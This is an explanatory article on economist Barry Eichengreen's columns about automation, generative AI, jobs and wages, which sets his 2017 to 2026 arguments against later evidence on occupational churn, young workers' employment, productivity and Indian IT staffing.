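# Barry Eichengreen on AI, jobs and wages

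## What has Barry Eichengreen written about AI and work?

Barry Eichengreen is an American economist and economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, best known for his work on the gold standard, international money and financial crises. He has published no dedicated study of artificial intelligence and work. His views on it come from a handful of newspaper columns written between December 2017 and October 2026, with a 2018 book on populism as background. Only the oldest column is mainly about jobs. It came out five years before ChatGPT, so it concerns robots, voice assistants and the machine learning of its day. The columns first discuss generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request, in May 2023.

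Eichengreen has taught at Berkeley since 1987 and was senior policy adviser at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1997–98, according to Central Banking's profile *Barry Eichengreen*. The World Economic Forum's profile *Barry Eichengreen* lists him as a past president of the Economic History Association and as the author of *Golden Fetters*, his history of the gold standard and the Great Depression. Unemployment is a recurring subject in his work. In 1988 he and the economist Timothy Hatton edited *Interwar Unemployment in International Perspective*. *The Populist Temptation*, published thirty years later, is about how economic grievance affects politics. He therefore came to automation as a historian of mass unemployment, though the unemployment he had studied had more to do with money and spending than with machines.

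Eichengreen publishes his columns through Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers in many countries. Project Syndicate's page *Barry Eichengreen* listed 201 pieces in January 2025, going back to 2003. He usually writes about currencies, central banks and Europe. Each of his columns on technology is under a thousand words, which leaves room for an argument and a few examples but little data. Newspapers reprint the columns under their own dates, so the 2017 column on automation can appear as a piece from 2018.

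### The economic terms

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines replace workers faster than the workers find other work. When a telephone company installs automatic exchanges, for example, its switchboard operators are technologically unemployed while they look for other work. An estimate of how many tasks machines will take over is therefore not enough to forecast unemployment, which also depends on how quickly machines replace workers and how quickly those workers find new jobs. Most of the joblessness of the 1930s arose because spending collapsed, and people lost work that no machine could do.

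A machine is a substitute for a worker when it reduces demand for that worker's labor and a complement when it increases that demand. The economist Timothy Taylor gives an example of each in *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist. The automatic telephone exchange was a substitute for operators, while the internet was a complement for Taylor, who used to walk into the library stacks to find a cited article and now checks many more from his desk. Taylor takes the distinction from Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, who call a technology "pro-worker" when it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. The same machine can be a substitute for some workers and a complement for others, as the exchange put operators out of work but created work for the technicians who maintained it. Greater demand for someone's labor can lead to more hiring or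 better pay, which is one reason to consider jobs and wages separately.

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses and that prompts many further inventions. Electricity, a standard example, lit houses and also let factory owners give each machine its own motor and rearrange the floor. An IMF article (2025) groups AI with steam, electricity and information technology. According to the article, AI had made only a modest contribution to productivity up to then, and its full benefit is expected to require new ways of organizing work. The article adds that, if information technology is any guide, the effect should still arrive sooner than it did with the older technologies. Eichengreen's May 2023 column refers to the steam engine as one of the "earlier general-purpose technologies", which implies that he counts generative AI as another.

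Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain, and economists often use it as a measure of technical progress. Eichengreen worked through an example in a May 2021 column that The Japan Times (2021) carried. US total factor productivity grew by 0.5% a year in the five years before COVID-19, and the IMF was forecasting GDP growth of 1.5% a year for 2023–2026. If productivity growth rose to 2%, he wrote, GDP growth would double. The sum behind this is simple, provided that the forecast assumed productivity growth would stay at 0.5%:

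- forecast: 0.5 (productivity) + 1.0 (labor and capital) = 1.5
- faster productivity: 2.0 (productivity) + 1.0 (labor and capital) = 3.0

An economy growing at 1.5% a year takes about 47 years to double in size, and one growing at 3% takes about 23, which is why he remarked that incomes would double in one generation instead of two. Total factor productivity doesn't measure who gets the money. A factory raises it by making the same goods with the same equipment and half the staff, or by keeping everybody and making twice as much. A forecast of fast productivity growth from AI therefore doesn't imply any particular change in employment.

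### From automation to generative AI, 2017 to 2023

*Two Myths About Automation* is Eichengreen's most relevant piece on jobs. It carries a 2017 copyright, and the website Social Europe republished it on 12 January 2018. Responding to alarming headlines about robots and AI, Eichengreen mainly argues that the technology changes what people do within their occupations much more than it eliminates the occupations. His examples of AI are Amazon's Alexa, software that reads X-rays, and robots that help patients out of bed. He closes with a proposal on training.

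The column does not discuss pay, or the possibility that an occupation survives while the people in it earn less. Eichengreen's columns of 2021, 2023 and October 2026 on productivity, generative AI and AI finance do not cover pay either, and none of them contains the word "wage". Any statement of what he thinks AI will do to wages is therefore an inference from what he wrote about something else, usually demand for workers or incomes in general.

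*The Populist Temptation: Economic Grievance and Political Reaction in the Modern Era* (2018) follows populist movements in the United States and Europe from the nineteenth century to Brexit and the election of Donald Trump. It is indirectly relevant here because its history of how voters behaved when earlier economic changes left many people worse off may suggest how they would behave if AI did the same. But the book came out more than four years before generative AI became a mass product, so Eichengreen could not have meant it as a warning about ChatGPT.

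In his May 2021 column on the recovery from COVID-19, *Will the Productivity Revolution Be Postponed?*, Eichengreen answers that it probably will be, by years. He mentions AI once, in a list of scientific advances that also includes RNA vaccines, metamaterials, human genomics and nanotechnology. He mentions work a little more often, but only as a source of efficiency. He says that remote working may help firms organize themselves better and that meatpackers have renewed their efforts to automate. He doesn't discuss what happens to the meatpacking workers.

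Project Syndicate's summary above the column refers to a possible delay of "decades". In the text, Eichengreen expects that the advances will "most likely take years" to show in the statistics, and says that the inventions of the 1910s, his historical example, took "more than a decade". An editor may have written the longer figure, so it is safer to attribute the shorter one to Eichengreen.

Eichengreen devoted a column to generative AI in "Winners and Losers in the AI Arms Race", which Diplomatic Courier published on 10 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. He predicts that such models "will revolutionize the economy" but declines to give a date. The winners and losers of the title are countries. He compares the United States, China and Europe as places to develop and adopt the technology. For poorer countries, he sees both a threat to their advantage in cheap labor and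 some help with farming, credit and schooling.

Eichengreen mentions workers mainly in a question near the start of the column. India and the Philippines hope to grow by selling services abroad, and he asks whether they will still be able to as generative AI displaces coders and chatbots replace call-center staff. His wording takes the displacement for granted, but he is asking about the two countries' routes to growth rather than forecasting job losses, and he never returns to the coders or the call centers. He doesn't estimate how many jobs are at risk or say what an American or European office worker should expect. He ends with a hopeful sentence about AI producing more winners than losers, but since the column is about countries, it isn't clear that he means individual workers.

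### From 2024 to October 2026

The lists of Eichengreen's later columns include very little on work. Project Syndicate lists five from October 2024 to January 2025, on the dollar, the BRICS countries' currency plans, European policy, Germany's economic troubles and Joe Biden's presidency. The Biden column covers employment as part of its overall assessment. In the Germany column, he blames decades-old institutions that no longer suit the country, although in 2017 he had held up German worker training as a model. A later list, Interest.co.nz's page *Barry Eichengreen*, includes pieces on AI lending, a halt to chip production, and the stock-market flotations of SpaceX and other giant companies, among many on currencies and reserves. Neither list contains a column about AI and jobs, wages, training or basic income. The New Zealand site reprints only some of his columns (it omits those on Biden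 and Germany), so this is decent evidence that he has not focused on the subject, but weaker evidence that he has never written about it.

Eichengreen turned to AI itself in October 2026, when two columns appeared within two days. He wrote one of them with Will Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both also at Berkeley. The Mexican newspaper Vanguardia ran it on 15 October as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, 2026). It discusses how a pause in the development of the most advanced AI could work. They start from the warning by Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that AI threatens humanity's existence. They argue that governments could halt production of the chips needed to train new models because the supply chain for AI chips is so concentrated. The column is about preventing a catastrophe,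 unlike Eichengreen's 2017 discussion of nurses' aides and lawyers.

In his other column, *After the AI Bubble Bursts*, Eichengreen (2026) supposes that the companies building data centers, and the AI firms renting space in them, earn less than their investors expect. He describes two ways this could happen. The productivity benefits of AI "could be overhyped", in which case firms would buy less of it. Or customers could turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and run small versions on their own equipment, even on a laptop. He gives no probability for either.

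These outcomes would affect workers quite differently, although Eichengreen does not discuss this. If AI proves less useful than its sellers promised, it will presumably displace fewer people and do less to raise workers' output. If computing moves from data centers to laptops, lenders will lose their money, but the software's effect on jobs, whatever it is, will continue. A bubble in his sense could therefore burst even if AI has a large effect on work, so the column does not predict that the effect will be small.

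Most of the text is about the loans that finance data centers. Building a data center costs more than its sponsors have in free cash, so they borrow from private credit funds, which are lenders outside the banking system that negotiate each loan privately. Those funds get most of their money from pension funds, insurance companies and university endowments, and they also borrow from ordinary banks. If the data centers earn less than expected, the losses could spread to these investors and banks, and Eichengreen sees a resemblance to the mortgage crisis of 2007–08. He worries less about a fall in share prices, which he writes would slow consumption and investment but not necessarily cause a recession.

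Defaults could lead to a credit squeeze and then layoffs, as in 2008, including at firms that may never have used AI. Like interwar unemployment, the kind Eichengreen knows best, these job losses would be caused by a fall in spending. But his column traces the effects of defaults only as far as the lenders, and it doesn't forecast employment either if AI works or if it proves unprofitable.

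## Does AI eliminate occupations or change the work within them?

In his 2017 Social Europe column, Eichengreen argued that AI would mostly change the work within occupations. He denied that machines were destroying jobs any faster than before. He also wrote that "transformed is not the same as threatened" when discussing the skilled jobs that people had once considered safe.

### Was job destruction speeding up?

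Eichengreen was answering headlines, including one about a forecast by the research firm Forrester that automation would eliminate 9% of US jobs in 2018 and one about a McKinsey estimate that a third of US workers could be jobless by 2030. He replied that total factor productivity had stagnated since 2005 in the United States and other advanced economies, so technical progress was not accelerating. He added that the mix of occupations had been changing more and more slowly since the 1980s, so job destruction was not accelerating either.

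The productivity figure is weaker evidence about jobs than it looks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo think workers have most to fear from "so-so" technologies, which replace labor without raising productivity much. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) summarize the argument in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, using automated checkout as an example. A shop that installs it needs fewer cashiers, but customers now do the scanning, so the gain in efficiency is small. Many such machines could eliminate a lot of jobs and leave productivity almost unchanged.

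Occupational churn measures job destruction more directly. It is the number of jobs added in growing occupations plus the number lost in shrinking ones, as a share of all jobs at the start. Suppose that an economy has 1,000 jobs, and that over a decade its growing occupations add 60 while its shrinking ones lose 40:

- churn: (60 + 40) / 1,000 = 10%
- net growth: (60 − 40) / 1,000 = 2%

Anyone who looked only at total employment would see a quiet decade with 20 extra jobs, and would miss the 40 that disappeared.

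Eichengreen took his claim about churn from *Is Job Disruption Historically Low in the US Economy?* (2017), which Timothy Taylor had posted on his blog, Conversable Economist, less than two weeks earlier. Taylor was reporting on *False Alarmism* (2017), a study by Robert Atkinson and John Wu for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation. Atkinson and Wu, who tell policymakers to "calm down", used census records going back to 1850, sorted into the occupational categories of 1950.

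| Period | Churn per decade |
|---|---|
| 1850–1870 | over 50% |
| 1920–1980 | above 25% |
| 1980s and 1990s | around 20% |
| 2000s | 14% |
| 2010–2015 | 6% (five years only) |

The last figure covers five years. At the same pace, a full decade would have produced about 12%, close to the figure for the 2000s. Farming also explains part of the long decline. It accounted for a third of all churn in the first decade of the twentieth century but less than 3% since the 1970s, and a country can only move out of farming once. Eichengreen used a similar point to argue that AI would not repeat the Industrial Revolution.

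Atkinson and Wu's method differs slightly from the plain sum that Eichengreen describes, because they first subtract total employment growth. If every occupation grew by 10% in a decade, the plain sum would be 10% and their churn would be zero. That seems sensible, since nobody has to change occupation when all occupations grow together. The slowdown doesn't depend on the old occupational categories, since ITIF still finds that churn fell from 46% in the 1960s to 18% in the 2000s when it uses the 2010 categories.

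Deming and colleagues also measured churn by comparing each occupational group's share of all jobs at the start and end of a period and adding up the sizes of the changes, whether up or down. If the growing occupations in the example above began with 500 of the 1,000 jobs, their share would rise from 50% to 54.9% (560 of 1,020), the share of the others would fall by as much, and churn would be 9.8 percentage points. By this measure, too, Eichengreen was right about the pace of change when he wrote, as 1990–2017 was the calmest period since 1880.

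Churn picked up soon afterwards, and between 2010 and 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s, although twelve years allow more time for change than a decade. Retail sales lost 850,000 jobs from 2013 to 2023 while the economy added more than 19 million. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024. Deming and colleagues suspected that AI contributed to the decline in retail, through the software that online shops use to set prices and manage stock. They thought it was too early to see any effect of ChatGPT and could not say how much of the rest was a temporary result of the pandemic.

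None of these measures captures change inside an occupation, which Eichengreen thought mattered most. Suppose 100 lawyers spent half their week searching for precedents in 2017 and none of it ten years later. If there are still 100 lawyers, churn is zero, even if their pay has halved. Low churn could therefore mean that technology was changing jobs from the inside, as he believed, or that it was changing very little.

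### Lawyers, nurses' aides and radiologists

Eichengreen wrote that machines were already more efficient than legal associates at finding precedents, and that AI could read X-rays and diagnose illnesses. But he argued that an attorney remains indispensable because she knows her client well enough to say whether a messy divorce calls for negotiation, mediation or a trial. When she helps to choose a jury, she can combine data with what she knows about the people in the case. Nurses' aides, in his account, remain useful because they have learned to recognize patients' moods and needs. He expected them to work alongside robots that would progress from getting patients out of bed to giving physical therapy and even "emotional succor".

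Eichengreen's argument requires only that occupations contain many tasks and that, when machines take over some, workers can use their experience on the rest, with continual retraining. It does not require that there be some task machines could never do. Occupations built around one task have done worse. The United States had 114,473 elevator operators in 1950, according to ITIF, and practically none by 1990, because passengers could push the buttons themselves.

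Radiology is a good test of Eichengreen's X-ray example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products with US regulatory clearance, some of which look for tumors or help to draft reports. Yet hospitals are short of radiologists, according to Matt Robinson's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026). Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is and sign the report. Eichengreen's argument would predict that hospitals still need radiologists, although an aging population has also contributed by increasing the demand for scans. If the number of patients had stayed constant, the same software might well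 have reduced the number of radiologists.

AI has since weakened some of the human advantages in his other examples. In 2017, he cited Alexa as evidence that machines could communicate. A current chatbot can hold a long conversation about a divorce and set out the case for negotiating, mediating or going to court, so an attorney is no longer the only source of that advice. She may still know the client better, and she is professionally accountable for her recommendations. A chatbot can also respond to a patient's low mood with some tact, which was part of the nurses' aide's advantage, but it can't physically help the patient out of bed.

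### How much more work would there have to be?

An occupation can survive yet employ far fewer people. Imagine a law firm whose lawyers work 10,000 hours a month, 4,000 of them on research. If AI does all the research, the same cases need only 6,000 hours, and the firm must take on about 67% more cases to keep its lawyers as busy as before. If its caseload grows by only 30%, the work takes 7,800 hours and the firm needs about 22% fewer lawyers, even though in Eichengreen's terms their job has changed and not disappeared.

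Whether demand could grow that much depends partly on price. If lawyers' time is the firm's only real cost, the AI is nearly free, and the firm passes on the whole saving, a case becomes 40% cheaper. Clients who then buy 67% more cases spend about the same as before (1.67 × 0.6 ≈ 1). Lawyers' total hours therefore hold steady if clients keep their spending constant, and rise if clients spend more because prices are lower. If the partners keep some of the saving as profit, prices fall by less and clients have less reason to buy more.

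Deming and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole sectors. Farmers became much more productive, but people can only eat so much, so they spent a smaller share of their income on food and farm employment fell. Deming and colleagues think a similar fall is unlikely in education and health care, because people want more of both as they get richer. That makes Eichengreen's nurses' aides look safer than his legal associates, since it is hard to say how many more contracts and lawsuits people would want at 60% of today's price.

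The demand needed to preserve workers' hours rises steeply as AI does more of the work. If AI does 10% of the hours, the firm needs 11% more cases. At 80% it needs five times as many cases, and at 90% ten times as many. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI did 90% of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. That would preserve employment only if customers wanted about ten times as much. Eichengreen wrote that there would "continue to be demand" for workers in existing occupations, but he didn't estimate how much.

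The total also doesn't show who works the remaining hours. Junior lawyers do much of a firm's research, and senior lawyers do most of the advising. Even if the caseload grew by the full 67%, the firm might hire fewer juniors and more experienced lawyers.

### US employment since ChatGPT

Economy-wide studies have found little sign that AI is eliminating occupations. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, compared the mix of occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they described the labor market after 33 months as "characterized broadly by stability". The mix had changed about as much as it did in the early years of the personal computer and the internet, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). It was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the researchers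 said this began before AI was in wide use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that their analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear effect on employment.

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported a similar result for unemployment. The rate among workers whose tasks people often automate with the company's model Claude had not risen relative to the rate among other workers. The national rate was 4.2% in June. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory added that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database. McCrory works for a company that sells AI, but his conclusion contradicts its chief executive's warnings. His results and Yale's extend Eichengreen's 2017 claim about the pace of job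 destruction to the period of generative AI, which Eichengreen has not done himself.

Studies of young workers are less reassuring. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They follow the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do. They report in the August 2026 revision that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment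 at these firms rose by about 6%.

Earlier versions reported smaller headline figures, 13% with data to July 2025 and then 16% in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). Those figures came from a statistical model that accounted for events at individual firms, so they aren't directly comparable with the 19%. By the simpler measure used in 2026, the gap grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months.

The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations, not because those workers became more likely to leave or lose their jobs. The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Youth employment fell in the first group but held steady or rose in the second, where employment gains were clearest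 among workers over 40.

It is not certain that AI caused this. Excluding technology firms or allowing for interest rates makes little difference to the results, but allowing for education makes a large one. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 points worse than those in the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points worse once the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. They suggest that the pandemic may have harmed recent graduates' skills, or that AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, and that boom was fading before ChatGPT was released, but their relative decline has since gone well beyond a return to normal.

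A bigger problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. By 2024 it was 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll sample over a comparable period. The 2.2-point gap is statistically hard to distinguish from zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also say that estimates that account for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. The 19% figure is therefore a doubtful guide to the size of the national effect.

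A fall in hiring need not raise unemployment, because people who can't get one job often take another. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at national survey data for June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two points higher when it included those who wanted a job but weren't searching for one, but there was still no significant increase. In November, the journalists Irwin and Brown (2026) suggested in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring.

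Much of this fits Eichengreen's column. He called his conclusion good news for "incumbent workers", meaning people who already had jobs, and those are the workers who have kept their jobs. He also expected knowledge acquired on the job to keep its value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on such knowledge, while young workers have done worse in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge. But an aide has to be hired before she can learn to read a patient's mood, and Eichengreen did not consider what would happen if employers stopped hiring beginners. If AI caused the pattern in the payroll figures, an occupation can survive, as he predicted, and still become much harder to enter.

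### Wages

In 2017, Eichengreen predicted continued demand for nurses' aides but did not forecast their wages, which could rise or fall even if demand continues. In the law firm above, each hour of a lawyer's time now completes 67% more casework, so lawyers' pay could rise unless clients or partners take the whole gain. But if the caseload hardly grows, lawyers will compete for fewer hours of work, and their pay is likely to fall.

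Pay also depends on which tasks the AI takes over. David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose argument Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize, point out that removing the easy tasks leaves a job that demands more expertise. Fewer people can do it, so wages may rise even as employment falls. Removing the expert tasks can lower wages. A law firm that automates its filing still needs good lawyers for the hard cases, but if it automates the drafting of difficult contracts, a cheaper paralegal may be able to do the rest. The labor economist Guy Berger, like Eichengreen, expects more disruption within roles than across them. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) is gloomier than Eichengreen about this disruption and thinks it will often lower wages for the workers affected.

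So far, base salaries in the payroll data have followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young recruits has no obvious relationship with exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that opposite effects may be canceling out, or that employers are slow to change wages. Their figures leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where AI exposure is high.

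A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that among new graduates with the most exposed college majors, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This is compatible with the flat salaries at ADP's clients, because a graduate who works in a shop after failing to find a job as an analyst lowers the average in the Census study but does not change what analysts earn.

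## Who gains and who loses, and how long does adjustment take?

The US figures on jobs and pay cover less than four years of generative AI. Eichengreen argued in May 2021 that a major technology usually takes longer than that to raise productivity. If he is right, the figures may include some of AI's early losses and few of its later gains.

### The delay before productivity rises

In his Japan Times column, Eichengreen considered whether the changes firms made during COVID-19 would bring back the fast productivity growth of 1996–2004, when retailers, wholesalers and financial firms adopted digital methods. He doubted that it would return soon, because productivity growth was slow to pick up after the influenza pandemic of 1918–20. By then the economy already had the internal combustion engine, Ford's assembly line, radio receivers that could pick up distant stations, and cheaper ways of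 making fertilizer. Productivity growth rose somewhat in the 1920s, but the full effect came only in the 1930s.

Eichengreen attributes the timing to changes in business and infrastructure that accompanied the inventions. Firms used the idle time of the Great Depression to reorganize production, and the firms least able to do so closed. Trucks could do little to improve distribution until the government built roads.

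He had already compared steam with electricity in a 2015 paper, which NBER's *Secular Stagnation* summarizes. For many years, steam engines served mainly textile mills and railways, a fairly small part of the economy. Electricity reached many industries and households within decades, so it did more for growth. Generative AI has uses in almost any office, which suggests a shorter delay than steam had. According to Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), the historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's gains came only after 1830 and that gains from information technology came much faster. The "more than a decade" seen in one historical case is therefore not a rule.

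So far the US data are compatible with a delay. Productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. But the acceleration began before ChatGPT came out. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute it to earlier causes and judge AI's effect small so far. They find that adoption is growing rapidly, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. One would also expect these figures if AI were never going to do much for productivity, so they can't confirm Eichengreen's argument.

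*AI's Economic Winners* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites two very different forecasts. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Anthropic estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in labor productivity (output per hour of work). In Eichengreen's example, GDP growth doubles from 1.5% to 3%, and Acemoglu's figure would supply less than a twentieth of the extra 1.5 points a year. However, Acemoglu was working from estimates of what AI could do in 2024, and it can now do far more.

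The institutions around AI may be the slowest to adjust, and the spread of AI may depend on them as the spread of trucks depended on roads. Frey argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that companies will need audit trails and clear standards of due diligence before they let AI agents move money or file paperwork. Regulators, insurers and courts take longer to settle such matters than AI companies take to release a model.

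### What a delay means for workers

Job losses from AI can come before the productivity gains. A firm can stop hiring junior staff in the month it buys an AI system, but it may need years to reorganize its work well enough to grow and hire again.

The productivity gains of the 1930s are an uncomfortable example because they came during mass unemployment. When an inefficient factory closes, average productivity rises and its workers lose their jobs. The inventions of the 1910s did not cause the Depression, but their full effect on productivity did little to help people who were out of work in 1933. Eichengreen was writing about budgets and inflation and did not draw this conclusion himself.

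Slow adoption also has an advantage for workers. Suppose AI will eliminate 100 of an occupation's 1,000 jobs, and everyone who loses one takes a year to find another:

- over two years: 50 jobs lost a year, so about 50 people out of work at a time
- over ten years: 10 jobs lost a year, so about 10 people out of work at a time

If 30 people retire each year anyway, the slower change needs no dismissals, because employers can hire 20 beginners a year instead of 30. That is much easier on existing staff, but ten young people a year miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got. This is similar to the pattern in the US payroll data.

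CFR suggests that AI's effects may differ by country. American firms can cut staff quickly, so they may see both the efficiency gains and the disruption early. Europe could adopt AI more slowly and see less of both.

### The Industrial Revolution, the Luddites and Asian handicrafts

Eichengreen argued in *Two Myths About Automation* that the coming change would not match the Industrial Revolution's huge shift of labor from farms to factories, because the vast majority of Americans already work in services (passage reprinted in DeLong 2017, *Should-Read*). This is a good argument against another mass movement between sectors, but it doesn't rule out upheaval within services. A programmer who becomes a care worker changes occupation, and probably pay and status, without leaving the service sector.

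The earlier move was hard on many people who lived through it. Friedrich Engels described how the spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, at first raised weavers' wages, because yarn became cheaper and people bought more cloth. Then manufacturers mechanized weaving too, and the remaining hand-loom weavers worked 18-hour days for collapsing pay. Kishtainy reports the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that British real wages stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, even as output per worker rose. Someone who started work in 1800 could have retired or died before wages began to keep pace with productivity, which Allen dates to after the middle of the nineteenth century.

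ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) calls this account of stagnant wages "at best contested". ITIF campaigns for innovation and so has an interest in the answer, but the dispute matters because a shorter pause in wage growth would make the Industrial Revolution a less frightening precedent. Even if average wages rose sooner, the hand-loom weavers were still ruined.

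Eichengreen wrote about British workers' protests in "Luddites and Laborers", a chapter of *The Populist Temptation*. The Luddites were textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. According to a review by Yee (2018), the chapter runs from Chartism, the working-class campaign for the vote that began in the 1830s, to Chamberlain. In the book, a political response usually follows unrest, as Diogo Senra Rodeiro explains in a review for LSE. Eichengreen wrote that social programs "indicated that the political class was listening". The response in Britain was slow. Nearly a century passed between the Luddites and the first state old-age pensions, and workers whose skills had lost their value bore the losses in the meantime.

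*Rage against the Machines*, a study of the "Captain Swing" riots of the 1830s, gives better evidence that machines can cause unrest. English farm workers attacked threshing machines in these riots, and the study finds more riots in parishes where farmers had adopted the machines. Parishes with riots might have differed in other ways, so the study isolates the machines' effect by using heavy soil, which affected where farmers adopted them. The result held, but there was less rioting where workers could find other jobs. This supports Eichengreen's emphasis on economic grievance and suggests that the harm depends as much on what other work is available as on the machine.

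His example in the 2023 column is bleaker. As British factory goods flooded world markets, handicraft industries in China and India could no longer compete, and he writes that income per person there stagnated and even fell. He refers to a half-century of British industrial leadership but doesn't say how long the damage in Asia lasted. The people who paid lived in other countries from the people who owned the machines, and no British government had to answer to them at an election. (In India, colonial rule makes it difficult to say how much of the damage the machines did.)

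### Which countries gain from generative AI?

Eichengreen's 2023 column in Diplomatic Courier mixes questions, possibilities and forecasts, so readers can easily think it is more pessimistic, or more confident, than it is.

| Subject | Eichengreen's position in May 2023 |
|---|---|
| The economy as a whole | Forecast: generative AI will revolutionize it, at an unknown date |
| US economic dominance | Question: will it increase? |
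| Export manufacturing in poorer countries | Question: will AI-powered robots take it over? |
| Services in India and the Philippines | Question: will AI close this route to growth? |
| Poorer countries' cheap labor | Risk: they could lose this advantage |
| Farm advice, credit and tutoring | Possibility: AI could help poorer countries |
| Winners and losers | Expectation: no reason for AI not to produce more winners |

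Eichengreen warns against exaggerating the advantage the United States gets from being first in AI. Netscape had an early web browser but lost to Microsoft, and Britain had lost its lead in income per person to the United States by the late nineteenth century. Europe's strict rules might slow AI there, but a single set of rules could help developers build on one another's work, as a common standard for mobile networks once helped Nokia.

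Later evidence supports his caution. CFR points out that a country can gain by using AI well even if others develop it. In Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025, the United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI, far behind Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The average across the countries in the study was 16.3%, but use was higher in rich countries than in poor ones. If the gains go to the countries that use AI most, AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries while narrowing the US lead over other rich ones.

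#### Indian software and Philippine call centers

India's software companies have not collapsed. The five largest added 16,055 employees from April to September 2026 (Business Standard, *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak*, 2026). The largest, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), had 598,056 employees in September (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026). The five firms' combined gain is very small, equal to less than 3% of TCS's workforce alone.

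By contrast, Mathrubhumi's *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026* (2026), an article in a Malayalam-language newspaper, cites data from the staffing firm Xpheno showing that headcount at major Indian IT companies fell by 3% in 2026. The two counts may be compatible, since Xpheno's covers IT and engineering staff and may cover different firms and months. Together they suggest that the industry has roughly stopped growing.

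AI is only one possible reason. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) blames economic uncertainty and geopolitics as well as AI's pressure on prices and productivity. If AI lets a team finish a project in half the time, the client will want to pay less for it, and the firm's export income can fall even if it dismisses nobody. Experts in Das's *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (2026) also caution that the extra staff don't necessarily mean steady demand has returned.

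TCS still recruits beginners. It took on 10,000 in the September quarter, while its total workforce grew by fewer than 4,500, so departures exceeded experienced recruits by more than 5,500. That differs from the fall in young workers' employment at American firms, although TCS may have hired more beginners in the past. For Eichengreen's question, growth matters more than layoffs, because a country with many young people entering the workforce needs its export industries to keep expanding. An industry that only keeps its existing staff is already a weaker route to development.

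The Indian figures don't settle his question about Philippine call centers, because programmers and call-center agents do different work. A software company can move its programmers to designing systems or checking what AI has written. A call-center agent spends most of the day answering customers, which is the task a chatbot takes over, so the job is more like the elevator operator's. Some callers will still need a person because their problem is unusual or they are upset. Whether the industry can survive on that work depends on how many such callers there are.

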